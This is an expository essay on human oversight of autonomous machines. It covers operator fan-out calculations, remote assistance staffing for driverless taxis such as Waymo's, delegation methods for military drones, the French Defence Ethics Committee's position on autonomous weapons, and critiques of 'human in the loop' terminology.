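A machine that can go longer without attention leaves its operator more time for other machines. Crandall and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against neglect, roughly the time since the operator last attended to it. A teleoperated robot can be very effective, but its effectiveness drops almost immediately once the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective, but neglect doesn't change its effectiveness. A robot that follows points on a map falls in between. They compare neglect to a slow radio link. An operator who turns to another robot delays control of the first, just as distance delays a signal to Mars, which can take around 45 minutes to get there and back.

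Researchers use this idea to estimate how many machines one person can manage, a number known as fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably by itself. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it ready to work by itself again. If each machine has a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, the operator can attend to 10 ÷ 2 = 5 others while one works alone, so she can manage six in all.

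But six turns of 2 minutes fill the whole 12-minute cycle, so the estimate holds only if the machines need help in strict rotation. If three stop at once, the third waits 4 minutes for her, and if all six stop, the last waits 10 minutes.

Even ordinary irregularity causes queues. Suppose both times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution commonly used in queueing theory. At least two of the six machines then need help simultaneously 58% of the time, and a machine waits nearly 3 minutes on average for the operator. About four machines are working at any moment, compared with five under strict rotation. If she manages only four machines, the average wait falls to about 1.3 minutes.

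This calculation still treats the requests as independent, but a power cut that knocks out a district's traffic lights could lead every driverless car there to request help within a minute or two. The operator also needs time to find out what has happened to each machine. If that takes an extra minute, interaction time rises to 3 minutes and the original estimate falls from six machines to just over four.

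How much the wait matters depends on what the machine does in the meantime. A cleaning robot that stands still wastes a few minutes, but a drone may run out of battery.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 vehicles. This ratio doesn't show how many cars each person looks after, because some of the fleet may be parked and no car has an assigned person. A car's request goes to any available staff member with the right certification, who typically deals with it in seconds and is then free to take another. On average, the fleet completes about 34 paid trips for every hour a staff member works. By contrast, Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026,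 Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how their remote staff work. Waymo's reply describes jobs that range from checking whether a car is occupied or dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The staff do not steer or brake, and the driving software can reject or delay their suggestions. In one recorded case, the software held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

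While a Waymo car waits for an answer from remote staff, its software keeps driving and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over. Motional's cars typically come to a safe stop before they request help. At May Mobility, remote staff can approve a manoeuvre that goes beyond the car's pre-approved behaviour, so this supervised system includes an approval step for unusual manoeuvres.

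Waymo's staff are on the loop of supervision, because they look at a car only when it sends a request. They have less power than Sheridan's supervisor, who could take the controls, because the car's software can reject their suggestions and makes the final decision. Their advice still affects what the cars do. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, describes the case. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

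All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 people are enough. If each request took a person 30 seconds, then by the fan-out formula one person could look after 43 cars only if each car ran for at least 21 minutes between requests. Even then, there would be no slack if several requests arrived at once.

The exceptions have changed as the software has improved. In 2014 Cummings described computer vision as far behind human sight in many respects. Waymo's cars now drive over four million miles a week without anyone at the wheel. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6% now. The case for supervision still holds as long as people handle the remaining exceptions better than the software does.

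### Whether a supervisor must be able to pilot

The companies disagree about whether remote staff should ever drive. Tesla lets them take direct control as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for somebody to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cannot drive them remotely. One benefit is that an intruder who broke into the system couldn't steer a truck either.

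*Platform-Pilot-Supervisor (PPS) when Mixed-Initiative Become Entity Agnostic* (Xie, Herpson and colleagues, 2022) makes the disagreement easier to describe by dividing a team into three roles. The platform is the vehicle or robot that acts, the pilot directs it, and the supervisor oversees the piloting. A human or a machine can fill each role, and who fills it can change during a mission. PPS does not cover programming or learning, but it separates the job of supervising from the ability to pilot.

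Xie and colleagues classified existing designs and concluded that engineers had neglected some useful combinations. For instance, a supervisor might not be a pilot, or might call in different experts as the situation changed. They expected such arrangements to improve performance, but had not yet built and tested one. Aurora's staff resemble a supervisor who cannot pilot, while Tesla's can take over as pilots. Waymo passes collisions to a senior team, which is close to calling in an expert.

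Murphy advises, "You always want to be able to teleop!", because engineers need teleoperation to debug a robot or retrieve one that is stuck. She also warns against relying on it as a backup unless the designers have planned a smooth transfer of control. Her example is DarkStar, a drone whose satellite link had a seven-second delay. Its display was better suited to engineers looking for faults afterwards than to a pilot flying it. She concludes that even experts could not have taken over in time when it got into trouble.

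Tesla's limits fit this advice, because a delay that would be too long when rescuing a car at motorway speed can be tolerable when moving a stopped one at walking pace. Even Waymo, which insists that its staff only advise, has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move at 2 mph from a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Besides controls, a supervisor might need a pilot's knowledge. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that Waymo's staff in the Philippines, about half of the total, hold Philippine driving licences rather than US ones. Waymo answers that it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate. At Motional, a few remote staff have no licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. A driving licence is an imperfect test of fitness to supervise, because a person who cannot work the pedals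 may still know what a school bus's stop sign requires. But a supervisor who doesn't know that rule is unlikely to correct a car that breaks it.

### Alerts, safe defaults and practice

One objection is that people are bad at watching. Cummings's limit of 20 to 30 minutes on sustained attention applies to anyone, whether they are flying or only monitoring. Murphy adds that people generally find it harder to react to a problem quickly and correctly when a process is more autonomous. A supervisor may also have to notice the problem first, whereas a person at an approval gate knows when to make a decision.

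Supporters of this view reply that nobody should have to constantly watch a machine that is working properly. Tesla's remote staff monitor a queue of requests, and modern autopilots warn pilots before the aircraft reaches its limits. Alerts work well when the software detects that a situation is difficult, but a car sends no request if its software misclassifies a situation with high confidence.

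Road works may be a case of this. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. The company said it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations", according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). If the cars drove into the work zones without classifying them as ambiguous, Waymo's remote staff would have had no reason to look.

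Companies can also try to make slow help harmless. An Aurora truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of taxis available when they have too much to do. This addresses the weakness in the fan-out estimate, because fewer cars make fewer simultaneous requests. Stopping to wait for help works less well where stopping is dangerous, as in a lane of fast traffic, and is impossible for an aeroplane in mid-air.

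People also need practice at the rare events they are there to handle. Cummings argues that a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. Automation takes away that experience, so employers have to provide it through training. Waymo trains its remote staff on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. May Mobility builds training simulations from sessions that its staff could have handled better.

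Simulations can cover only the failures that somebody has already seen or imagined. Another remedy, which Murphy mentions, is to automate less and keep people involved. In factories this can be more profitable, because people then respond to problems faster and more accurately. It also reduces the labour saving that made supervision attractive, since each person can look after fewer machines.

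## The case for limits set in advance

Supervision works only if someone has time to notice a problem and act on it. A car's airbag must start inflating within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, but a person needs about a fifth of a second to react even to a signal they are expecting. Engineers therefore decide years beforehand how sharp a deceleration should set off the airbag.

A nuclear reactor's protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction if the power, temperature or pressure passes a limit set in advance. Operators can also do this by hand, but in a fast power surge they might be too late. The crew of a ship under missile attack may also have too little time to act, so the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles without human intervention.

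Supporters of limits set in advance regard all these machines as under human control, although nobody acts on them while they work. People have fixed what the machine is for, where and for how long it may operate, what it may act on and what must make it stop, and they check the results afterwards. On the grid, people are in the loop of programming, out of the loop of piloting and perhaps out of the loop of supervision. The same arrangement can suit slower work. An owner could give an agent a budget of £50, access to one folder and a deadline of six o'clock, and then go home.

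An airbag reacts to a few measurements in the same way every time, so engineers can test it in most of the situations where it will be used. A group of aircraft that must find its own way to a target needs more complex instructions.

### Five ways to delegate

In *Delegation Architectures*, Christopher Miller looks for those instructions in how people delegate to one another. A supervisor who delegates remains responsible for the outcome but gives the subordinate a wide or narrow window of authority. Miller distinguishes five methods of delegating, which a supervisor can combine. His main example is an airfield-denial mission, in which uncrewed combat aircraft put an enemy airfield out of use.

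| Method | What the commander might specify | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The airfield is to be destroyed | Achieve this by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| Plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission: approach, attack, return | Follow the plan regardless of the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Constraints | Do not fly through this valley or use this type of munition | Avoid these things, or report that it cannot |
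| Stipulations | Use this target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point | Include all of these, or report that it cannot |
| Policy | This mission matters more than any other now under way | Choose whatever scores best under the policy |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when circumstances change. If another unit destroys the airfield overnight, aircraft given only the plan will still bomb it, while those given only the goal can stay at base because it has already been achieved. But a goal also permits "any available means", including some that the commander would have forbidden if she had thought of them. Constraints and stipulations rule out some of those means in advance.

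Miller and his colleagues built a prototype called Playbook, named after the book of moves a sports team learns. The operator picks a type of mission, marks the required points on a map, and can fill in details, such as whether the aircraft approach in formation, or leave them to planning software. The software completes the plan or reports that it can't, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

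Policy is for orders that a commander must give well in advance, for circumstances nobody can predict. It states how good or bad various outcomes would be, without specifying what to do. Miller's working example allocated radio bandwidth on a battlefield. Each policy statement assigns a value to a kind of request. The software checks the statements in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and uses the first that matches. A request for weather information might be worth 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if it serves a reconnaissance task and comes from a particular satellite.

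A commander's superiors have policies too. Suppose she values a request at 0.9, her superior values it at 0.5, and the rule is that the superior's value prevails. The value becomes 0.5. If the next officer up values the request at 0.7 and has chosen to average that with the 0.5, the final value is 0.6. The machine can therefore act on the priorities of three people who have not seen the request.

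The Playbook prototype used only plans and stipulations, and a separate system handled policy. Both were proofs of concept, and Miller had not yet rigorously tested whether either improved people's performance. He also concedes that delegating to a badly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

### The French committee's dividing line

France's Defence Ethics Committee gives the fullest version of this view. The armed forces minister appoints its 18 members, who include officers, officials and researchers. In its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, the committee accepts what it calls partially autonomous weapons and rejects fully autonomous ones.

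Before using a partially autonomous weapon, a commander assesses the situation and sets a framework for the mission: the target, the limits of space and time, the rules of engagement and any other constraints. Within this framework, the weapon may compute how to identify, intercept and engage targets, and then do so. It may not leave the framework without the approval of the chain of command. If an emergency calls for a different framework, command must receive an alert and explicitly validate the new one. Command must also approve any mission that departs from the original framework before one weapon assigns it to another. Afterwards, command must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action.

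The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, go beyond its framework, and compute decisions without a human commander assessing the situation. The committee argues that such a weapon would break the chain of command, give no assurance of complying with the law of armed conflict, and violate the honour and humanity to which French soldiers commit themselves. It wants France to refuse to use, make or export these weapons, but supports research into countering an enemy's.

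The committee requires technical and organisational safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders who neglect to assess the situation or report on it. Good intentions are not enough to make a weapon acceptable, because whether the same weapon was acceptable would then depend on how careful its commander was. The safeguards could include certification, a device for aborting a manoeuvre, and orders that people confirm by two different means.

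The committee allows that a partially autonomous weapon may contain software that can change its rules during a mission, as long as command prevails, although it suggests using machine learning only between missions. It also does not rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications would bring an advantage that command could accept. These allowances blur the committee's distinction, which then depends less on whether a weapon can change its rules than on whether a person must validate the change and whether the safeguards enforce that requirement.

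Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, explains its reasoning in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. His examples of existing weapons that might count as partially autonomous include the Israeli Harop, a munition that circles until it finds a target, and the Sea Hunter, an American drone warship. He considers it legitimate to suspect that France renounced a weapon nobody wanted in order to legitimise the ones it does want. He replies that the committee meant to direct attention to the weapons that matter, and that these are still acceptable only under certain conditions.

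Five years later, Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report to the French National Assembly, called the French criterion excessively formal and easy to circumvent. States could develop weapons that stop just short of the line but can be switched to greater autonomy, and he expects states would make that switch in a war. He compares this, with reservations, to states that stay just below a nuclear threshold. The objection is strong because the difference between the permitted weapon and the forbidden one could be a software setting, which outsiders would have trouble inspecting. The committee's demand for safeguards built into the design helps only if the state that owns the weapon cannot easily remove them.

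Pribetich also says the French approach leaves the final decision to engage to a human. Yet the committee includes engagement among the tasks that command may assign to the weapon. Both descriptions can be right only if the commander makes the decision to engage when sending the weapon out within its framework, which advocates of approving each attack consider too early.

Differing definitions make it harder to compare this position with others. The committee notes that some weapons the ICRC calls autonomous would be semi-autonomous in the French doctrine centre's classes. But the ICRC (2026) wants to rule out only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, so the two bodies' positions are closer than their terms suggest.

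The committee supports delegation but is cautious about responsibility. If a gun like the Phalanx destroys a friendly aircraft, investigators have to do more than look for the person who ordered the shot. They have to ask who decided to use the gun in that place, whether that person knew of the possible error, and whether the designers had documented the risk. The committee wants armed forces to set out these responsibilities beforehand. A written framework would at least give investigators a record of what the commander authorised.

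### What changed in 2025

In February 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee turned to military AI in general, including software that sorts acoustic recordings or helps a vehicle's crew spot people at the edge of a forest. Its *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces* limits every system to defined uses for which it has been tested and approved, and calls for repeating the checks when the system or its use changes. A drone could stay inside its permitted area and hours and still break this rule if engineers had tested its software only over desert and the area was a city.

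The committee also wants commanders to be able to adjust how much a system does automatically. It gives the example of saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more weapons than the defenders can deal with one by one, so a commander might automate tasks that people would perform in calmer conditions. At every level of automation, commanders keep the right to reject the system's result, and their superiors must treat their doubts as legitimate.

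Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Amendement N° AE1*, an amendment from the left-wing party La France insoumise, that flexible automation seems to compromise France's promise never to accept total autonomy in weapons. They credit the observation to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations. The committee's wording supports them only in part. It leaves the adjustment to command and never suggests that a weapon might adjust itself, but it doesn't repeat the 2021 rejection either. The government cites both opinions in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, and still describes regulating partially autonomous weapons as part of France's position.

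If a commander can raise or lower the level of automation during a fight, control depends partly on limits set in advance and partly on somebody following events closely enough to know when to change the level.

### When the limits stop fitting

Suppose the aircraft have taken off for the airfield with a fixed target, a permitted route and two hours to complete the mission. After half an hour, families fleeing the fighting take shelter in a hangar. The aircraft are still within all their limits, but the commander would not have set them if she had known families would be there.

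Miller's machines must report when a plan no longer works, for example because of equipment failure, headwinds or enemy countermeasures. This requirement doesn't help here, because the plan is working. The families haven't made the airfield any harder to destroy, so a system that checks only its progress towards the goal won't report them.

A policy might do better. If it gives a very low value to any outcome that kills civilians, it covers the hangar case even though nobody predicted it. But the aircraft's sensors would have to detect the families, and its software would have to classify them correctly. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand how to weigh the families' lives against the destruction of the airfield, whereas advocates of human approval want a person to make that judgement at the time.

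The committee describes a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and childlike features, and observes that even soldiers do not always resolve such a dilemma the same way. It uses the example to argue against fully autonomous weapons, but the example also counts against a partially autonomous weapon unless the framework keeps that weapon away from places where such people might be.

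The committee relies largely on people to notice that something has changed. Soldiers must have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the weapon is about to do, and take control when necessary. Designers should consider whether the weapon must report unexpected events and uncertainty. In 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee added that training must teach personnel to recognise when an AI function is degraded or insufficient. These measures put a person back on the loop of supervision. The committee therefore combines limits with supervision wherever possible, and relies on limits alone only when there is too little time or the radio link doesn't allow supervision.

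A review after a mission can correct the limits for the next one. If an agent with a £50 budget buys the wrong software licence, its owner can ask for a refund and forbid such purchases in future. But correcting the limits afterwards would not help the people in the hangar.

### Narrow limits, expiry and safe states

One reply is to make the limits so narrow that little can change inside them. Suppose changes that make the limits unsuitable happen at random, on average once in 100 hours of operation. A ten-hour mission then has a 9.5% chance of meeting at least one (1 − e^−0.1), and a one-hour mission has a 1% chance. Ten one-hour missions together still have a 9.5% chance. Splitting the mission helps only because a commander can reassess the situation before each launch, which requires ten assessments instead of one.

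Restricting the area can also reduce the number of surprises, but it limits what the machine can do. The committee lists the ability to stay in a zone for a long time among the main benefits of partially autonomous weapons, and mentions the vast distances of the Sahel. An army that needed a new assessment for every hour and every few square kilometres would lose much of that benefit.

Permission can also expire. If a captain's order to leave the ship's gun on automatic lapses after four hours, no shot will depend on an assessment older than that. The gun could still fire on a friendly helicopter that takes off ten minutes after the order. And if the gun switches itself off during an attack, the ship is left undefended. The designers could let the crew renew the permission by pressing a button, but a crew that presses it six times a day may stop checking the radar picture first.

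Designers can specify a safe state for a machine that loses contact, such as returning to base or waiting. The committee also mentions self-destruction, adapted to the machine's speed and surroundings. An enemy who can jam the radio link could end the mission by triggering any of these responses, and a drone that destroys itself may drop wreckage on people below. The doctrine centre's rule that semi-autonomous systems keep strictly to their last orders can let the mission continue, but the machine then acts on limits that may become outdated while nobody can correct them.

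Some machines have no safe state. A driver can die if an airbag stays folded in a crash or inflates on a clear motorway.

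## The case against describing control as a loop

Suppose a company's software shows each supplier's invoice to a clerk and pays it 30 seconds later unless she vetoes the payment. Definitions differ on whether she is in the loop, on it or out of it, so some critics want to drop the loop terms. Others doubt that better definitions would help much, because a person can be in the loop without any real power, and because control varies in more ways than a single scale from "in" to "out" can show.

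### One clerk, six definitions

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, by Mikolaj Firlej and Araz Taeihagh, has a strict definition of "in the loop" that requires constant physical control. The clerk doesn't have that control, so the paper would put her on the loop, along with anyone else who can override a machine. Hobbs and Li would also put her on the loop, because they count a person as in the loop only if the machine takes no action without approval, and the payments need no approval.

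Firlej and Taeihagh don't keep to one definition themselves. When they discuss weapons, they use the same looser definition as Human Rights Watch, which requires only a human command. A drone that flies itself but waits for permission to fire would meet that definition, but not the one about physical control.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI, makes the answer depend on what happens after the 30 seconds. It puts a person in the loop if the application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. The person is on the loop if the application normally works by itself but people can correct or override its decisions afterwards, as with spam detectors and automated credit decisions. If people cannot override the decisions afterwards, such a system counts as out of the loop.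 On a strict reading, the clerk is out of the loop if the bank won't recall a payment, even though she can stop any payment beforehand.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means that people supply the examples or feedback from which a system learns. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of an annotator who labels the cases a system repeatedly selects as most uncertain. By this usage, the clerk is in the loop only if developers train the software on her vetoes.

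Under two further definitions, she is in the loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) uses "human in the loop" for systems in which agents drive the decisions and people step in selectively. According to *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022), a history and critique of the terms, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used it in 2019 for the ability to intervene in every decision cycle.

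| Definition from | What puts a person in the loop | The clerk with 30 seconds to veto |
|---|---|---|
| *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* | Constant, uninterrupted physical control | On the loop |
| Hobbs and Li | The machine takes no action without approval | On the loop |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | The machine cannot complete a task without a person | On the loop if she can reverse a payment, otherwise out of it |
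| Machine-learning usage | People supply training examples or feedback | In the loop if her vetoes become training data; otherwise the term doesn't apply |
| Cheng and Cheng | The machine drives decisions and people step in selectively | In the loop |
| The EU expert group | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | In the loop |

"Out of the loop" is no clearer. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) applies it to people who take no part in a system's operation under normal conditions, which is close to what the German catalogue means by "on the loop". *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which is about teams that defend computer networks, makes "out of the loop" one of three levels of "in the loop". In that framework, the most senior analysts are out of the loop, although their job includes overseeing the AI.

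Specialists in one field may understand one another's use of these terms, but people from several fields have to read the contracts and laws that contain them. Whether a system is legal can then depend on its label. In the defence-surveillance case in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the developers cannot move the human onto the loop, however capable the technology is. A weapon that fires unless an officer vetoes the shot within 30 seconds would break such a rule under Hobbs and Li's definition, but might satisfy it under the expert group's.

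Anderson and Fort list ten meanings of "human in the loop", four of "on the loop" and eight of "out of the loop". They trace much of the confusion to two ideas of the person's role. Engineers working on missile fire control in the 1950s treated the operator as a component. They thought the operator's task should be no more complex than a simple amplifier's, and that a mechanism should replace the operator where feasible. They also wanted somebody to monitor the system for safety. Removing the person would therefore be progress under the first idea but would take away a safeguard under the second. Anderson and Fort call this a logical contradiction, but it looks more like two jobs with the same name, since a factory can sensibly want fewer people turning valves and more people watching the gauges.

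### Presence without power

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, a person could be in the loop and change nothing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can get round them by having an official press a button. Fourteen stress that officials may use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Taken together, the seven suggest that the official should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information, but none sets a standard for judging whether the input in a particular case is meaningful.

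Green argues that requiring officials to oversee algorithms can do harm. A legislature or court accepts a doubtful algorithm because an official can overrule it. If officials seldom catch its mistakes, as Green concludes from experiments and field studies, the public gets the algorithm without the protection that was supposed to justify it. And when a decision goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Much of his evidence comes from risk scores, facial recognition and older decision aids, so it doesn't settle how well people check newer systems. His reasoning still applies wherever an agency relies on an untested human check.

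As a remedy, he would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. People would then exercise control mainly by deciding whether to use the machine at all, which none of the grid's four rows covers.

### What the person is there to do

A law that requires a human in the loop may not specify why. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles a lawmaker might have in mind. The person might correct errors, deal with emergencies, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or take responsibility. They might also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the machine.

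These roles require different things. If the clerk is supposed to catch false invoices, she needs the original order, the delivery note and probably more than 30 seconds. If she is there to slow payments so that somebody has time to report a fraud, a longer timer could replace her. If the company just wants a name to give the auditors, she needs only a login. A rule that doesn't specify her purpose lets the company choose whichever role is cheapest.

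Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for a common mistake among lawmakers, who add a person to supply an ability that an algorithm lacks and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", such as the one the 1951 air traffic committee drew up. Combining a person with an algorithm creates new problems. For example, the person may lose practice or see only the information that the machine passes on.

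The three authors disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, but their argument doesn't depend on who is right. They want the law to regulate the whole system of people and machines, and they consider the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices a useful model.

### The moral crumple zone

Taking responsibility is the role most likely to hurt the person who fills it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who bears the blame for a system they had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

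One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. An account that covers only the pilots' mistakes omits the role of automation, which had reduced their practice and then left them to fly the aircraft when its speed readings were unreliable.

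Operators are sometimes at fault, so the term doesn't fit every case in which somebody blames one. Fault depends on what the operator could have noticed and done. If a false invoice goes through because the clerk is chatting on the phone, she is at least partly to blame. If 20 invoices appear on her screen at once and she has 30 seconds to check them all, she has a second and a half for each, and most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the queue. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a similar argument about the law. Failures are often outside the person's control, so responsibility should depend on how effective a given set-up allows the person to be, to avoid making the person a scapegoat.

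### Humanwashing

If mentioning a human reassures customers and regulators, companies have a reason to mention one whether or not that person achieves anything. In *humanwashing*, a term modelled on greenwashing, promoters and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its disadvantages.

The article also questions whether a typical decision system contains a loop at all. A thermostat measures the temperature it has changed, but a bank's software refuses a loan and moves on to the next case without receiving any information about the result. The everyday meaning of "in the loop" also makes the phrase misleading. Someone who keeps a colleague in the loop sends her information and usually expects her to do nothing. A manager who receives a weekly list of refused loans is in the loop in this sense, but she controls none of the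 decisions.

This objection applies to loan decisions but not to every kind of AI. A coding agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, which is a loop in the engineer's sense. *Humanwashing* itself accepts the term for robots.

Learning can also be a real loop. In interactive machine learning, people correct a system's output, the system changes, and they correct it again. But according to *Humanwashing*, engineers do not design learning loops to provide oversight. Suppose radiologists label scans to train a tumour detector, and a hospital uses it to send patients home without any doctor looking at their scans. The supplier can truthfully claim that it developed the product with humans in the loop, because the radiologists were in the loop of learning. Their labels may well have made the detector more accurate. But nobody is in the loop of piloting or supervision,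 so nobody can correct the detector when it misses a tumour.

The article advises asking whether a claim about humans in the loop concerns training or decisions. If it concerns decisions, the next step is to ask for evidence that the person has an effect on them. Without it, the claim is probably humanwashing. However, Baum and Laux point out that a watchful person who never intervenes still provides assurance, because they would have stopped a faulty result. The evidence therefore has to come from cases in which the machine is wrong. For instance, the company could plant some false invoices among the real ones and count how many the clerk vetoes.

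### Shneiderman's two axes

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* expresses the spectrum from "in" to "out" of the loop as a formula, in which human control and machine autonomy each range from 0 to 1 and one falls as the other rises. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, rejects this trade-off. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he plots human control and computer automation on separate axes, so a design can be high on both.

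A bicycle has little automation and gives its rider a lot of control, while an airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control over when it inflates. A mousetrap has little automation and gives its user little control. A modern digital camera can combine high automation with high control, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject, angle and moment, and can override the settings.

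Part of the explanation is that the camera and the photographer do different jobs. For a single job, such as setting the exposure of one picture, either the camera's value takes effect or the photographer's does. The grid can represent this division by giving each process its own row. But control can also mean getting the result one wants. Automatic focus gives most photographers more control in that sense, because more of their pictures come out as they intended. A list of who does which job wouldn't show that improvement.

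Shneiderman also suggests putting people at the centre and speaking of computers in the loop. *Humanwashing* objects that this keeps the image of a loop, which still reduces the many ways people and machines combine to movement along one line.

### The "Human Where?" scale

Anderson and Fort stop measuring a person's relation to the machine. Their scale rates how the person takes part in the community that produces it, with a score from 1 to 3 in each of three categories:

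| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The community treats the person as replaceable by anyone | It treats them as experienced in several activities | It develops the technology around their own skills and life |
| Guidance | The system merely registers their use of it | Developers act on their suggestions | They design complex parts with others |
| Persistence | They contribute to one phase | They contribute until the project reaches its goals | Their contribution carries over into other projects |

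There are 27 ratings, from IGP111 to IGP333. For driverless cars, Anderson and Fort give IGP112 or IGP113 to an attendant who can only press a red button to stop the car. Remote staff whose advice the car follows rate IGP222 or IGP223, and the software's developers rate between IGP222 and IGP233. Under the EU expert group's terms, the attendant would be "in command" because they can shut the system down. Anderson and Fort consider this term misleading for somebody who had no part in designing the car.

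Participation is different from control, though. A developer with a rating of IGP233 may be asleep while the car heads for a pedestrian, and the attendant with IGP112 may be the only person who can stop it. The scale is useful for Anderson and Fort's ethical question of whether a project treats people as replaceable parts, but an investigator can't use it to determine who could have prevented a crash.

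### Approval gates and veto windows

Baum and Laux think "in" and "on" are worth keeping if they describe a person's causal role instead of their position. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process needs their contribution to produce an effective result. A person is on the loop if the process produces a result by default, but they can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

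The simplest test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Let r(h) be the result when the person contributes h, and let h = 0 mean that they contribute nothing:

- In the loop: r(0) is no result, whatever the case.
- On the loop: r(0) is a result, and r(h) ≠ r(0) for at least one h.

The clerk is on the loop because the software pays the invoices even while she is at lunch. She would be in the loop if suppliers had to wait for her to come back and approve each payment.

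Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation includes this difference, but only as one step among nine. Sheridan published a later wording of the scale with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
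| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
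| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

Between levels 5 and 6, the machine stops needing a person's approval to act and instead gives the person a limited time to veto the action. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, unlike the step from level 2 to level 3, which only shortens the list of options.

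Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out after the computer has acted. The scale doesn't specify whether the person can do anything with that information. Baum and Laux call control "asynchronous" when the person can change the software so that it acts differently next time, and they still count that person as on the loop.

Whether a gate or a veto window is safer depends on whether stopping the machine or letting it carry on would do more harm. If the person responsible falls asleep, a machine that needs approval stops, while one that is only subject to a veto carries on. A gate suits the invoices, provided that the clerk has time to read them, because a late payment does less harm than a fraudulent one. For a ship's gun under missile attack, stopping is more dangerous than carrying on.

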